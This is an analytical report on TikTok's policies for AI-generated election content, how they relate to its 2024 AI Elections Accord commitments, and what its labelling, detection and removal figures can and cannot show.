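# TikTok's rules on AI-generated content and their enforcement in the 2024 elections

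## What TikTok promised and what its rules banned

TikTok, a short-video platform with more than a billion users, signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The accord is a voluntary pledge by technology companies to detect and address AI fakes meant to deceive voters. Voters in more than 40 countries were due to choose their leaders that year, and convincing fakes had already appeared in campaigns. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) describes faked recordings of a liberal candidate in Slovakia discussing plans to rig an election, and robocalls mimicking President Joe Biden's voice that were used a month earlier to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

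TikTok has separate rules for AI fakes, election misinformation and covert influence operations, but discussions of its record often treat them as one problem. The accord covers only AI fakes. A false claim about polling hours is election misinformation whether or not it was made with AI. A covert influence operation is a network of accounts that work together to sway public debate while hiding who runs them, and its posts may be neither AI-generated nor false.

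### What the accord asked

The companies set out their promises in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), a short text that sets no numerical targets and provides for no auditor or penalties. Twenty companies signed it at the launch, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. The Munich Security Conference, which convenes the signatories, later listed 27. O'Brien and Swenson called the accord "largely symbolic" on the day it launched.

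The accord was also temporary, as the signatories committed to their steps "through 2024". In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation brought together 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the accord and the future of AI in elections. The conference names no successor on its page about the accord.

The accord targets Deceptive AI Election Content. The term covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceive people about how a candidate, an election official or another of the "key stakeholders in a democratic election" looks, sounds or acts. It also covers AI-generated audio, video and images that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The definition excludes crude fakes because they aren't convincing, and obvious parodies because they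 aren't deceptive. It also excludes AI-written text and "cheapfakes", which are manipulations made by traditional means, although the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes.

The signatories made eight commitments:

1. Develop technology that reduces the risk, such as watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers.
2. Assess their own AI models for the risk.
3. Seek to detect Deceptive AI Election Content on their platforms.
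4. Seek to address appropriately what they detect.
5. Share good practice, tools and technical signals with one another.
6. Tell the public how they handle such content.
7. Keep talking to civil society groups and academics.
8. Support public awareness and media literacy.

For a platform that distributes other people's videos, most of the weight falls on commitments 3 and 4.

### "Detect" and "address", phrase by phrase

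Commitment 3 begins "Seeking to detect", so companies promised only to try. It covers only content that was intended for public distribution, which excludes private messages, and that "could be mistaken as real". It says their efforts "might include" detection technology, reading the identifiers that AI companies attach to their files, content moderation services, letting creators disclose their use of AI, "and/or" giving the public a way to report suspected fakes. Because of the words "might" and "and/or", a company could use just one of these methods and still claim to comply.

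Commitment 4 has the signatories seek "to appropriately address" the content "we detect", so TikTok can't breach it by missing a fake. A failure to notice one falls under commitment 3. The accord doesn't define "appropriately", and elsewhere it has the signatories act "in line with their own policies and practices". Their response "may include" publishing policies and working to give viewers the context to tell when AI made or manipulated something. Removal is not among the examples. O'Brien and Swenson noted that the companies weren't committing to ban or remove deepfakes, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that the accord was not an attempt "to impose a straitjacket on everybody".

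The firmest wording in this part of the accord protects speech. Platforms "will pay attention to context" when they act, and they are to take special care not to harm satire, art, documentaries, teaching material or political speech. A platform that deleted every AI video of a politician would remove many fakes but go against the accord.

This wording could mean that signatories had to adopt measures, such as a policy, a disclosure tool, detection technology or a reporting button, or that they had to achieve results. Under the second reading, a platform where most election fakes stayed up unlabeled would have broken its promise whatever tools it had installed.

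The accord's wording supports reading it as a promise to take measures. "Might" and "may" don't create duties, nobody defined what share of fakes had to be caught, and the signatories stated that no combination of tools could fully mitigate the risk. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said at the time that the language wasn't as strong as one might have expected. The accord's purpose supports reading it as a promise of results. Its goals include "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents, and the conference presented it to the public as a pledge to "detect and counter" harmful AI content, which would lead a voter to expect the fakes to be caught.

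TikTok had already published a policy on AI fakes in March 2023, eleven months before it signed the accord. If having such measures were enough to satisfy commitment 4, TikTok would have satisfied it before the accord existed, and signing would have changed nothing. "Seeking" to detect fakes therefore has to include trying to improve detection that the company knows misses nearly everything.

### The rules of March 2023

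TikTok's Community Guidelines set out what users may post. TikTok can remove posts that break these rules. For milder problems, it can leave a video on the platform but keep it out of the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos.

When TikTok signed the accord, its rules on AI fakes were in *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), a chapter of its guidelines that used the older term "synthetic media" for content that AI had created or modified. TikTok banned synthetic media that showed realistic scenes unless the poster clearly disclosed it, for example with a sticker or caption reading "fake" or "altered". It also banned all AI likenesses of minors and private individuals. It gave "more latitude" for public figures, meaning adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, officials, business leaders or celebrities. It banned their likenesses only in political or commercial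 endorsements, or where the video broke another rule.

On a help page from the same period, TikTok said it prohibited AI likenesses of public figures in endorsements, even when they were disclosed as AI-generated. It allowed artistic and educational uses, giving the example of a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance.

TikTok also banned material that someone had "edited, spliced, or combined" in a way that might mislead people about real events. This rule covered manipulation done without AI as well. It is less clear whether it covered a clip generated entirely by software, since no one spliced anything to make it.

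### The rules of April 2024

On 17 April 2024, two months after signing, TikTok released a new version of its rules, *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024), which took effect on 17 May. TikTok now used the term AI-generated content (AIGC) for images, video or audio created or modified by AI. Creators had to disclose content that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited if it showed realistic-looking scenes or people. They could use TikTok's creator label or a clear caption, watermark or sticker. They did not have to disclose minor retouching.

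The larger change was in what a label could not cure. AIGC may still be harmful "even when appropriately labeled", TikTok (2024) warned, and the new version listed the cases. TikTok banned misleading AIGC or edited media that falsely showed:

- a report that seemed to come from an authoritative source, for example a well-known news outlet;
- an emergency, for example a war or an earthquake;
- a politician or other public figure committing a crime, behaving anti-socially, or suffering harassment or degrading treatment;
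- a public figure giving an opinion on politics, on a product or on a public matter such as an election;
- a person or group giving a public figure political backing, or condemning them.

The 2024 ban went well beyond endorsements. A fake of a senator denouncing a trade treaty is hard to call an endorsement, so the 2023 text required only a label. The 2024 text banned it even with a label. But the new ban was narrower in one respect, because the 2023 rule had banned any AI likeness of a public figure in an endorsement, even if the endorsement was real. The 2024 rule applied only if the video was misleading and showed something false, so a politician who used an AI double to state their real views would only need to disclose it.

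TikTok still allowed a public figure's likeness in "certain artistic or humorous settings", and now gave a spoof about a politician as an example. In its rules on enforcement, TikTok (2024) also made public interest exceptions for content that would otherwise break the rules, including satirical, artistic, documentary and educational material. Moderators were to weigh context above all. These rules closely match the accord's clause on expression.

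### Election misinformation and paid politics

Two further bans applied to election videos regardless of how anyone made them.

In both the 2023 and 2024 versions, TikTok's rules on election misinformation banned false or misleading content about how, when and where to vote or register, who may vote or run for office, the laws and procedures of elections, and final results. These bans covered the election process, not lies about a candidate's voting record. Under the 2024 rules, TikTok might exclude misinformation from the For You feed if it could hinder a voter's ability to make an informed decision, but it did not promise to remove it. A user who lied about a senator's record in an ordinary video therefore risked lower reach, but risked removal if the video showed an AI-generated version of the senator telling the same lie.

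The second ban covered paid political promotion, political advertising, and fundraising by politicians and parties. This included creators paid to support or oppose a candidate. According to TikTok's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, the ban applied to ads for or against a candidate, leader or party, and to ads that advocated a stance on a public issue in order to influence a political outcome. TikTok switched off advertising features for the accounts of governments, politicians and parties, with exceptions for governments in cases such as public health. This ban applied to political ads even if they were accurate, and it did not cover unpaid deepfakes.

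### Four imagined videos

The differences are easier to see on cases. Suppose users upload these four videos:

| Imagined video | March 2023 rules | April 2024 rules | Deceptive AI Election Content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous singer endorses a candidate; AI fake, labelled | Banned | Banned | Doubtful |
| A prime minister does a TikTok dance; AI fake, labelled | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| A candidate takes a bribe; AI fake, no label | Banned, chiefly for the missing label | Banned, label or not | Yes |
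| An election official's cloned voice gives the wrong voting day | Banned as election misinformation | Banned as election misinformation | Yes |

TikTok's rules were stricter than its promise in the case of the singer's endorsement. Both versions of the rules ban the video, even with a label, but the accord may not cover it. A singer may not be a "key stakeholder" in an election, and a prominent label makes it harder to argue that the video is deceptive or that viewers could mistake it for real.

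TikTok's rules on AI-generated content allow a video of a prime minister dancing, as long as it doesn't break another rule, such as the one on harassment.

The bribe example shows what changed in 2024. Under the 2023 rules, the clear violation was the missing disclosure. If the uploader had added a sticker reading "fake", TikTok would have had to rely on its harassment rules or its clause about spliced material, neither of which clearly applied. From 17 May 2024, falsely depicting a public figure committing a crime was a violation even with a label.

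The cloned-voice clip gives the wrong voting day, which is election misinformation whether or not AI produced it, so a moderator can remove it without identifying it as AI-generated. The clip could also break the AIGC rules because it pretends to come from an authoritative source. This overlap makes it harder to count AI fakes later, since removals like this one may be recorded as election misinformation.

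### Where the rules fell short of the definition

Overall, TikTok's 2024 rules were broader than the accord's definition. They covered edited media made without AI, fake news reports, fake disasters, celebrities and product endorsements, and they also applied to labelled fakes. The ban on election misinformation fully covered the half of the definition about voting information.

TikTok's rules on fakes of candidates were narrower than the accord, which covers any deceptive fake of a candidate's "appearance, voice, or actions". TikTok's guidelines banned fakes of public figures in listed situations, such as committing a crime, taking a political position, being endorsed or being "degraded". On its face, the list did not cover an AI video of a candidate lying in a hospital bed two days before the vote, or finishing a marathon that the candidate never ran. Neither video shows a crime, a political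 position or an endorsement, and calling an ill candidate "degraded" would stretch the word. TikTok's separate policy summary, *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, described the ban more broadly, as one on AI-generated content that could mislead viewers about real events, "including" the listed cases. The list in the guidelines did not have "including" or any similar word.

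The gap between TikTok's promise and its bans was narrow in practice. An unlabelled hospital video would still break the disclosure rule, and TikTok could add a label, which would count as addressing the video under the accord. But in the 2024 version of its rules, TikTok moved missing disclosure from the list of banned content to a separate section and did not state what would happen to a video without a disclosure.

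A smaller uncertainty is whether local election officials counted as public figures. TikTok included government officials only if they had "a significant public role", which a volunteer at a polling station hardly has. The volunteer would therefore count as a private figure. TikTok banned AI likenesses of private adults made without permission, but only if it became aware that permission was missing, which in most cases would require a complaint.

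### The wording since 2025

TikTok rewrote the guidelines again after the 2024 elections. It announced the new version on 14 August 2025, effective 13 September (TikTok, 2025). The summary paragraph on AI no longer mentioned public figures or endorsements, and barred content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals".

Two trade publications interpreted the change in opposite ways. Storyboard18's *TikTok tweaks guidelines with new rules for LIVE creators, AI content* said the missing language on endorsements raised questions about what TikTok might now tolerate. Social Media Today thought the new wording covered more potential misuse than the old.

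The full rules support Social Media Today's account. TikTok attached them to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. The detailed list still bans fakes of a public figure "taking political stances" or commenting on public issues that the person never addressed, as well as "a political endorsement or condemnation that never happened". The list now follows the words "such as", so its entries are examples of a general ban on AIGC that misleads about a matter of public importance. That ban clearly covers a fake that shows a candidate as ill. The gap in the 2024 rules therefore closed about ten months after the American vote.

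Two other additions would have been useful in 2024. TikTok stated that its staff may remove, restrict or label unlabelled content, depending on the harm it could cause. It also made realistic content on public matters ineligible for the For You feed if the content could be misinterpreted and TikTok has not yet confirmed that it is AI-made. This lets moderators slow the spread of a suspected fake before they are sure of it. TikTok kept its bans on election misinformation and paid political advertising. It restated both bans and the labelling requirement ahead of Israel's 2026 election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *TikTok sets policy for AI-generated content ahead of Israel's Knesset elections*.

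TikTok revised its 2025 guidelines again on 24 September 2026, according to a notice recorded that August in a change log of its *Community Guidelines* (2026). In Taiwan, 黃 (2026) described the revision in *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* as a clearer rewording and restructuring. *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms, preserves the summary line on AI as it stood on 25 September. TikTok still required clear labels on realistic depictions of people or scenes and still banned AIGC that harms individuals or "misleads about matters of public importance".

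## How AI videos were labelled and detected

By the end of May 2024 TikTok had some version of every method that commitment 3 of the accord suggests, from a disclosure setting for creators to a way for users to report fakes. Much of the detail comes from TikTok's (2024) letter of 24 May to US senator Mark Warner, who had asked the company nine questions ten days earlier. Some of the methods label a video so that viewers know AI was involved, while others send it to a moderator, who decides whether it breaks a rule. TikTok banned some fakes of public figures even if they were labelled.

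### Labels that creators add

Someone who uploads an AI video can switch on a disclosure setting, launched in September 2023, that shows viewers the creator label, "Creator labeled as AI-generated". A caption or sticker also counts as disclosure. In its report on the second half of 2024 under the EU disinformation code, TikTok defined the "significantly edited" content that creators must disclose as content that shows people doing or saying something they never did or said, or alters their looks until they are hard to recognise. TikTok found it difficult to decide what should require disclosure, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a summary of a case study that TikTok submitted to the non-profit.

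An AI disclosure in a caption is easier to miss than TikTok's own label, which appears on the video straight away in both the app and a browser. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, found that creators often put the disclosure deep in a list of hashtags, where viewers had to expand the description to see it.

Self-labelling depends on the creator's honesty, and someone who fakes a candidate's confession to swing an election is unlikely to turn on a setting that labels the video as AI-generated.

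### Labels that TikTok adds

TikTok automatically labels videos made with its own AI effects as "AI-generated", and creators can't remove the label. These videos are easy to label because TikTok supplies the effects and doesn't have to detect anything.

In May 2024 TikTok began to apply the same label to images and videos made elsewhere if they carry Content Credentials, which are signed metadata showing how a file was made and whether AI was used. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone creates an image with a participating AI tool, the tool writes and signs the metadata so that other software can check who issued it and whether anyone has tampered with it. When a user uploads the file to TikTok, the platform's system looks for the metadata and adds the label if it shows that AI was used, so nobody has to judge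 whether the image looks fake.

This only works if the tool attached the record, and in 2024 only some tools did. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company* collects statements that signatories made in September 2024. Adobe, OpenAI and Microsoft each named an image generator whose output carried credentials. OpenAI had not yet added them to Sora, its video model, which was then in a limited preview. Google was "actively exploring" how to use them. So a few weeks before the American vote, these companies were mainly marking still images, which is of limited help to a video app. Anyone who wanted to avoid the label could also pick a tool that didn't attach credentials. TikTok warned Warner that automatic labels might increase only gradually at first.

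The Content Credentials record must also survive until the upload. A screenshot removes it, and a platform that doesn't support the standard may strip it, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels. Adobe's Dana Rao offered a partial answer when TikTok adopted the standard, telling Fortune (2024) that Content Credentials combine metadata with watermarking and digital fingerprinting. But TikTok described only the metadata to Warner. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), published a year after the American election, TikTok conceded that labels can disappear when someone edits or re-uploads a video. As a further safeguard, it announced an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read.

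Audio was a bigger gap for elections. TikTok told Warner that it would read credentials on audio-only content "soon", but its September statement still mentioned only images and videos. The faked Slovak recordings and the robocalls in Biden's voice were audio. McAfee, a security company that also signed the accord, wrote in its September statement that most deepfake videos mislead viewers mainly through AI-made or AI-altered sound. If someone adds a cloned voice to real footage in an ordinary editing program, the video may carry no record of the voice tool.

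### How a video reaches a moderator

To detect fakes that have no disclosure or credentials, TikTok needs classifiers, models that estimate from the content itself whether AI made it. TikTok's letter to Warner gives the least detail on this subject. He asked what classifiers TikTok was developing and how far they relied on AI vendors. TikTok replied that it "continues to develop and test models" to help detect and moderate AI-generated content, then discussed metadata. It didn't tell him what the models looked for, whether they checked every upload or how often they were wrong. Warner also asked whether TikTok labels content based on its classifiers' results. TikTok answered by describing its AI effects, the creator setting and Content Credentials.

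A platform has some reason to withhold details about its detection methods, since they help people evade detection. But publishing an error rate, or the number of videos the models caught, would have revealed little that could help them.

In its EU report, TikTok attributed an increase in removals during the second half of 2024 to better automated detection. By November 2025, it listed its detection models among its labelling methods. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TikTok planned to test detection of accounts that post AI spam about politics, finance and medicine.

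Fakes that have already been identified are easier to catch than new ones. TikTok told Warner that it continuously searches for reposts of AI content it has removed. It added in its policy summary that it searches for clips and keywords related to known AI content, and tries to catch similar versions of misleading clips that are spreading elsewhere online. These searches don't help with a new fake until somebody has identified it. Companies could identify new fakes faster by sharing information, and Warner asked whether TikTok would commit to a common database of violating content. TikTok said it would welcome further initiatives and gave the example of StopNCII, a service that sends platforms digital fingerprints of intimate images shared without consent. It named no equivalent for election fakes.

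TikTok also flags a video for further review once it reaches "certain levels of popularity" in views. This is a sensible use of moderators' time, but many people will have seen the video by then, and in the last days of a campaign there may be no time to correct any false impression it gave.

TikTok's moderators can ask fact-checkers to assess whether a claim is accurate. The fact-checkers can't remove or label anything on TikTok themselves. In May 2024 TikTok worked with 18 fact-checking organisations covering more than 50 languages. More than 250 other organisations could report content through a separate channel.

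TikTok users can report a suspected fake by pressing and holding on the video, then choosing "Report", "Misinformation" and "Deepfakes, synthetic media, and manipulated media". This route is weakest against the most convincing fakes because users have to suspect the video first. When Warner asked whether public figures had a separate reporting tool, TikTok described only the general one and a form for reporting impersonation accounts. Microsoft, by contrast, had built a portal where candidates, campaigns and election authorities could report fakes of themselves, according to its statement to the AI Elections Accord.

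### How many videos got labels

In May 2024 TikTok told Warner that "more than 37 million" creators had used the disclosure setting since the previous autumn. It gave the same number in its September statement. TikTok had probably reused an old figure, since otherwise almost nobody new had used the setting in four months. The number counts people who used the setting at least once, so it doesn't show how many videos they labelled.

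For the second half of 2024, TikTok reported 6,362,451 videos with the creator label and 2,970,847 with the automatic label in the EU. The web version of TikTok's report repeats the creator-label figures, country by country, in a column for removed videos, which must be a mistake. Greer (2025) wrote in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* that creator-labelled videos rose 36% to more than 8.7 million in the first half of 2025, which fits a starting point of about 6.4 million labelled videos. Automatically labelled videos rose 81% to about 5.5 million. Greer's totals also include Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

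The ratio of creator labels to automatic labels varied widely between countries. In Poland, automatic labels outnumbered creator labels by about 316,000 to 204,000. In Greece, TikTok counted 26 creator labels for every automatic one.

TikTok said it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos worldwide by November 2025. According to C2PA, it had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026.

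The share of AI videos in Europe that had a label in the second half of 2024 is unknown, because TikTok hasn't published how many AI videos people uploaded. A rise in labels could come from better detection, more disclosure by creators or more AI videos. The label counts also include harmless uses of AI effects and leave out videos whose creators disclosed AI only in a caption.

The EU keeps a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. TikTok also doesn't appear to use the database's tag for synthetic media.

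### Independent tests of the labels

Researchers have also uploaded AI files to see whether TikTok labels them, and sampled posts to see how many AI videos already have a label. The tests described here took place in 2025 and 2026, so they can't give a labelling rate for 2024, when the AI tools and TikTok's systems were different. But they test methods that TikTok was already promoting that year.

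In an October 2025 test, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own in-app tool, about 17 months after it started reading Content Credentials. TikTok may not have been entirely at fault, since some AI tools were attaching credentials inconsistently at the time. TikTok declined to comment on the record, and none of the companies that responded disputed the findings.

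In 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. TikTok labelled about a third of the files uploaded to it, compared with 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest. Results varied with the AI tool, the platform and the device used to upload the file.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with more tools on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from an empty account. After 24 hours, TikTok had labelled ten of them. Two of the seven misses are easy to excuse because the files carried only a visible watermark, but four others had Content Credentials that a free public tool could verify. TikTok labelled seven of the 11 files with such credentials. It missed both files from OpenAI, although Instagram and X labelled them.

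When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, they found that TikTok and its rivals had removed most of the original identifiers. Only TikTok consistently attached its own AI label to the file as new credentials, which another platform could then read.

Upload tests use clean files straight from the AI tool, so they probably overstate how well the system works. Sampling videos on TikTok comes closer to what viewers see. Stanusch and colleagues searched TikTok for 13 hashtags, including #trump and #zelensky, in Germany, Poland and Spain in June 2025, and checked the top 30 results by hand. They found no disclosure of any kind on 58% of the AI videos in their first round of searches and 41% in the second. Creators were much less likely to disclose AI when they had mixed it with real footage, with labels on 17% of those videos compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI.

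All but one of the labels in that sample came from creators, but TikTok reported that automatic labels made up nearly 40% of its European total in the same half-year. A plausible explanation is that most automatic labels went to everyday videos made with TikTok's effects, which rarely rank high in searches about politics or history. If so, the millions of automatic labels in the EU reports are weak evidence about political fakes.

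By late August 2026 TikTok was doing more of the labelling itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 2,805 TikTok posts by searching for AI and for risky subjects such as war, migrants and Trump. They found AI labels on 21% of the posts, and creators had added only 37% of those labels. To estimate how much AI content was unlabelled, they also checked 500 posts from TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube by hand. Among the posts found by searching for risky subjects, they identified 43 realistic fakes, of which only 14 had a label from the creator or the platform. The sample is too small to rank TikTok against the others, but on each of the four platforms at least half of the AI posts on these subjects had no label.

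## What TikTok reported removing in 2024

TikTok published several sets of removal figures for 2024, but only one is for AI content. The others are for misinformation of any kind, political advertisements, and accounts in covert influence operations. The sets cover different periods and countries, so they can't be added together.

### AI videos

In the second half of 2024, TikTok removed 51,618 videos under its AIGC policy in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, its full report under the EU disinformation code. Users in the EU posted 50,806 of them.

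The web version of the same report mistakenly repeats the creator-label counts in the column for AI removals. That column adds up to 6,425,717 for the EEA, about 124 times the real figure. The PDF lists removals and labels in separate columns, and its total matches the one Greer (2025) gave in *TikTok’s Fifth Transparency Report* when TikTok released the report. The web version also mislabels another column, listing 12,196 accounts banned for impersonation under "Misinformation Policy".

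The correct figure, 51,618, covers removals under the whole AIGC policy, not just election deepfakes. The policy also applies to edits made without AI and to subjects such as fake disasters and product endorsements, and TikTok doesn't break the total down by subject. The total may also leave out some election fakes that moderators recorded as election misinformation. TikTok probably removed far fewer than 51,618 election deepfakes, but the number could be higher.

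Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed almost 21.2 million pieces of content in the EU in the same half-year for breaking its guidelines. About one in 400 of those removals came under the AIGC policy.

TikTok reported removing 469 videos under its AIGC policy in the weeks up to and including the French parliamentary election of 30 June and 7 July, and 34 in the four weeks up to and including Romania's presidential election of 24 November. It did not say that the videos were about the elections.

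TikTok removed surprisingly few such videos during the election periods, about 117 a week in France and 9 a week in Romania, compared with 325 and 36 a week over the whole half-year. The French campaign came mostly before the improvements in detection that TikTok reported for the second half of the year, but that can't explain the Romanian figure. Perhaps most AIGC removals had little to do with politics, so an election barely affected them. Or TikTok may have counted only election-related videos in these two chapters without making that clear. In that case, the totals of 469 in France and 34 in Romania would be the closest available figures to a count of election deepfakes.

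The European total starts on 1 July, so it misses the European Parliament elections in June. TikTok said removals increased in the second half of the year, which implies a lower total for the first half. The European total also excludes the American election. For that election, TikTok (2024) launched a US Election Integrity Hub on 4 September and promised continuous updates, including on "misinformation we're taking action on". This promise covered misinformation in general and didn't commit TikTok to counting AI fakes.

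### How many people saw the removed AI videos

TikTok counted about 404.9 million views of videos it removed under the AIGC policy, or roughly 7,800 for each of the 51,618 removed videos. Viewers in France accounted for 312.1 million of those views, or 77%, though users there posted 17% of the removed videos. Without France, the average falls to about 2,200 views per video.

| Country | AI videos removed | Views of removed AI videos |
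|---|---:|---:|
| France | 8,563 | 312,078,908 |
| Germany | 11,199 | 23,904,234 |
| Spain | 4,392 | 21,882,268 |
| Poland | 772 | 13,404,186 |
| Malta | 183 | 5,811,847 |
| Romania | 937 | 623,525 |
| Greece | 8,742 | 145,950 |
| Whole EEA | 51,618 | 404,896,598 |

The two columns cover different sets of videos. TikTok counted removals by the country where someone posted the video and views by the country where someone watched it. Dividing views by removals gives almost 32,000 views per video in Malta, a country of little more than half a million people, probably because people there watched videos posted elsewhere. The same calculation gives 17 views per video for Greece, perhaps because the audience was abroad or because TikTok caught the videos early.

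This also makes the European average of 7,800 views uncertain. It is too high if TikTok counted European views of videos posted outside Europe, because those videos aren't among the 51,618. It is too low if the European videos also had large audiences elsewhere.

Judging by the French view total, TikTok must have removed at least some AI videos only after they had found a large audience. A few very popular videos could account for most of the views, and TikTok doesn't identify them, so they may have had nothing to do with politics. The total also doesn't show how long the videos were up, since a popular video can collect a million views in an afternoon or over several months.

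TikTok reported that the number of "visitors per video" had fallen during the half-year and called this evidence of "an effective control strategy". The average would fall if moderators caught popular fakes sooner, but it would also fall if improved software started removing thousands of videos that hardly anyone had watched, even if the popular fakes stayed up as long as before.

### Misinformation of any kind

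TikTok removed over 43,000 pieces of content under its misinformation policies in the four weeks before and during the June 2024 European elections, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It also removed over 2,600 pieces under its civic and election integrity policies, which cover false claims about voting and results.

TikTok said the false narratives it had seen concerned migration, climate change, security and defence, and LGBTQ rights. The 43,000 could therefore include a doctored climate chart removed in those weeks, even if the chart didn't mention the election and wasn't made with AI. The 2,600 items relate more closely to elections, but TikTok didn't say how many of them used AI.

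TikTok reported removing more than 5,500 pieces of "election-related content" in Romania between the end of October and 17 December. That figure counts misinformation, harassment and hate speech together.

Fact-checkers handled only a small part of this work. TikTok's fact-checking partner reviewed 161 videos in the weeks before the French election. For the Romanian election, TikTok listed about six fact-checking tasks linked to election keywords. It also received 11 notifications about that election through a rapid response system that lets fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms. TikTok's moderators could consult a database of claims that fact-checkers had already assessed, so content that wasn't sent to fact-checkers may still have been checked.

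### Political advertisements

TikTok removed 36,740 ads in the EEA in the second half of 2024 for breaking its ban on political advertising. Greer credited better detection and automation. Romania accounted for 10,698 of the removed ads, or 29%, followed by Germany with 6,498 and France with 4,621.

Removals of political ads clearly rose around the Romanian vote, unlike the AI removals. TikTok removed 2,743 political ads there in the four weeks ending on election day, or about 690 a week, compared with an average of about 410 a week over the half-year.

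TikTok reviews ads before showing them, and it assigned the removed ads to countries according to where they "were displayed". This suggests that many of the 36,740 removed ads had passed the first review and reached users. The count doesn't measure how many other rule-breaking ads passed review and stayed up. Measuring that requires submitting ads that break the rules and seeing which ones TikTok accepts.

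The ban covers accurate ads too, so this total doesn't measure deception either. TikTok has a separate ad policy on synthetic and manipulated media, which it groups with three other misinformation policies. It removed only 137 ads in the EEA solely for breaking one of those four. If an ad also broke an older rule, such as the ban on political ads, TikTok counted it under that rule. A paid deepfake of a candidate would therefore normally be counted in the 36,740.

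TikTok gave no figure at all for influencers who took money to promote something, political or otherwise, without disclosing it, citing insufficient data.

### Covert influence operations

TikTok removes covert influence operations because of how the accounts behave. TikTok noted that such accounts often avoid content that would violate its guidelines by itself. Its investigators look for evidence that accounts are:

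- coordinating, for example by using the same devices or answering to the same organisation;
- misleading TikTok or its users, for example by hiding their location or posing as someone else;
- trying to manipulate public debate, for example about an election or a war.

Real supporters who openly agree to post the same slogan don't break this rule. TikTok removes a network only when its investigators are highly confident. They use leads from outside the company as well as signals from the app. In May 2024 TikTok replaced its quarterly disclosures with a dedicated report on these operations, and it now publishes the results monthly.

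TikTok counts accounts in newly disrupted networks separately from accounts that belonged to old networks and were trying to return. TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024) reports 12 newly disrupted operations for October and November, with 640 accounts in total. TikTok removed 31,992 returning accounts in the same two months, so adding the two counts together would greatly exaggerate the size of the new operations.

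The number of accounts is also a poor guide to influence. TikTok listed ten networks in its European report for the second half of 2024. The largest had 27,217 accounts and 70,892 followers, and a seller of fake engagement used it to post comments supporting the Romanian candidate Călin Georgescu and the AUR party. Another network, which was operated from Italy and promoted the Russian administration, had eight accounts and 3.8 million followers.

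TikTok removed the Georgescu network in December, after the first round of voting on 24 November. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, and on 17 December the European Commission opened a case against TikTok over the election. During the year, TikTok removed six networks aimed at Romanians, which supported several rival candidates. It found no networks focused on the French election.

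TikTok mentioned AI in its description of only one of the ten networks. That network had 68 accounts, operated from Moldova and promoted Romania's Social Democratic Party. Some of its accounts posted an AI-generated video of Stephen the Great, who ruled Moldavia in the fifteenth century. The video probably falls outside the accord's definition of Deceptive AI Election Content, because Stephen is not a "key stakeholder" in an election and nobody would mistake the video for real footage.

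The other nine networks may also have used AI. Investigators can remove a network without establishing how it produced its posts, and a chatbot could have written many of the repeated comments, although the accord doesn't cover AI-written text. TikTok's network figures therefore can't show how common AI was in these operations, and they are even weaker evidence about deepfakes.

### The proactive removal rate

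TikTok often illustrates its performance with the proactive removal rate, the share of removed videos that it took down before anyone reported them. For misinformation, the rate was over 96% around the European elections, and TikTok put it at more than 98% worldwide for the second half of 2024. The rate doesn't measure the share of all rule-breaking videos that TikTok catches, because it counts only videos that were removed.

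TikTok's proactive removal rate is the share of removed videos that it found before users reported them, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. Suppose users post 1,000 deepfakes of candidates. If TikTok finds and removes 98 itself, removes two more after users report them, and misses the other 900, its rate is 98%, although it removed only a tenth of the deepfakes. The rate would also be 98% if it had found 980 itself and removed the other 20 after reports. To estimate the share it missed, TikTok would have to check a random sample of all videos, including those nobody had flagged.

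Convincing deepfakes make the problem worse. If a fake fools both the software and the viewers, nobody reports it and the rate doesn't include it. The rate can rise when users get worse at spotting fakes.

A removal counts as "proactive" if TikTok takes the video down before anyone reports it, even if people have already watched it. Around the European elections, TikTok said it removed over 96% of the misinformation before anyone reported it and over 80% before anyone watched it. Greer reported that for election content, the share of removals with no views rose by 15 percentage points to 90% in the first half of 2025. The share in late 2024 must therefore have been about 75%, so people had seen roughly a quarter of the election content that TikTok removed.

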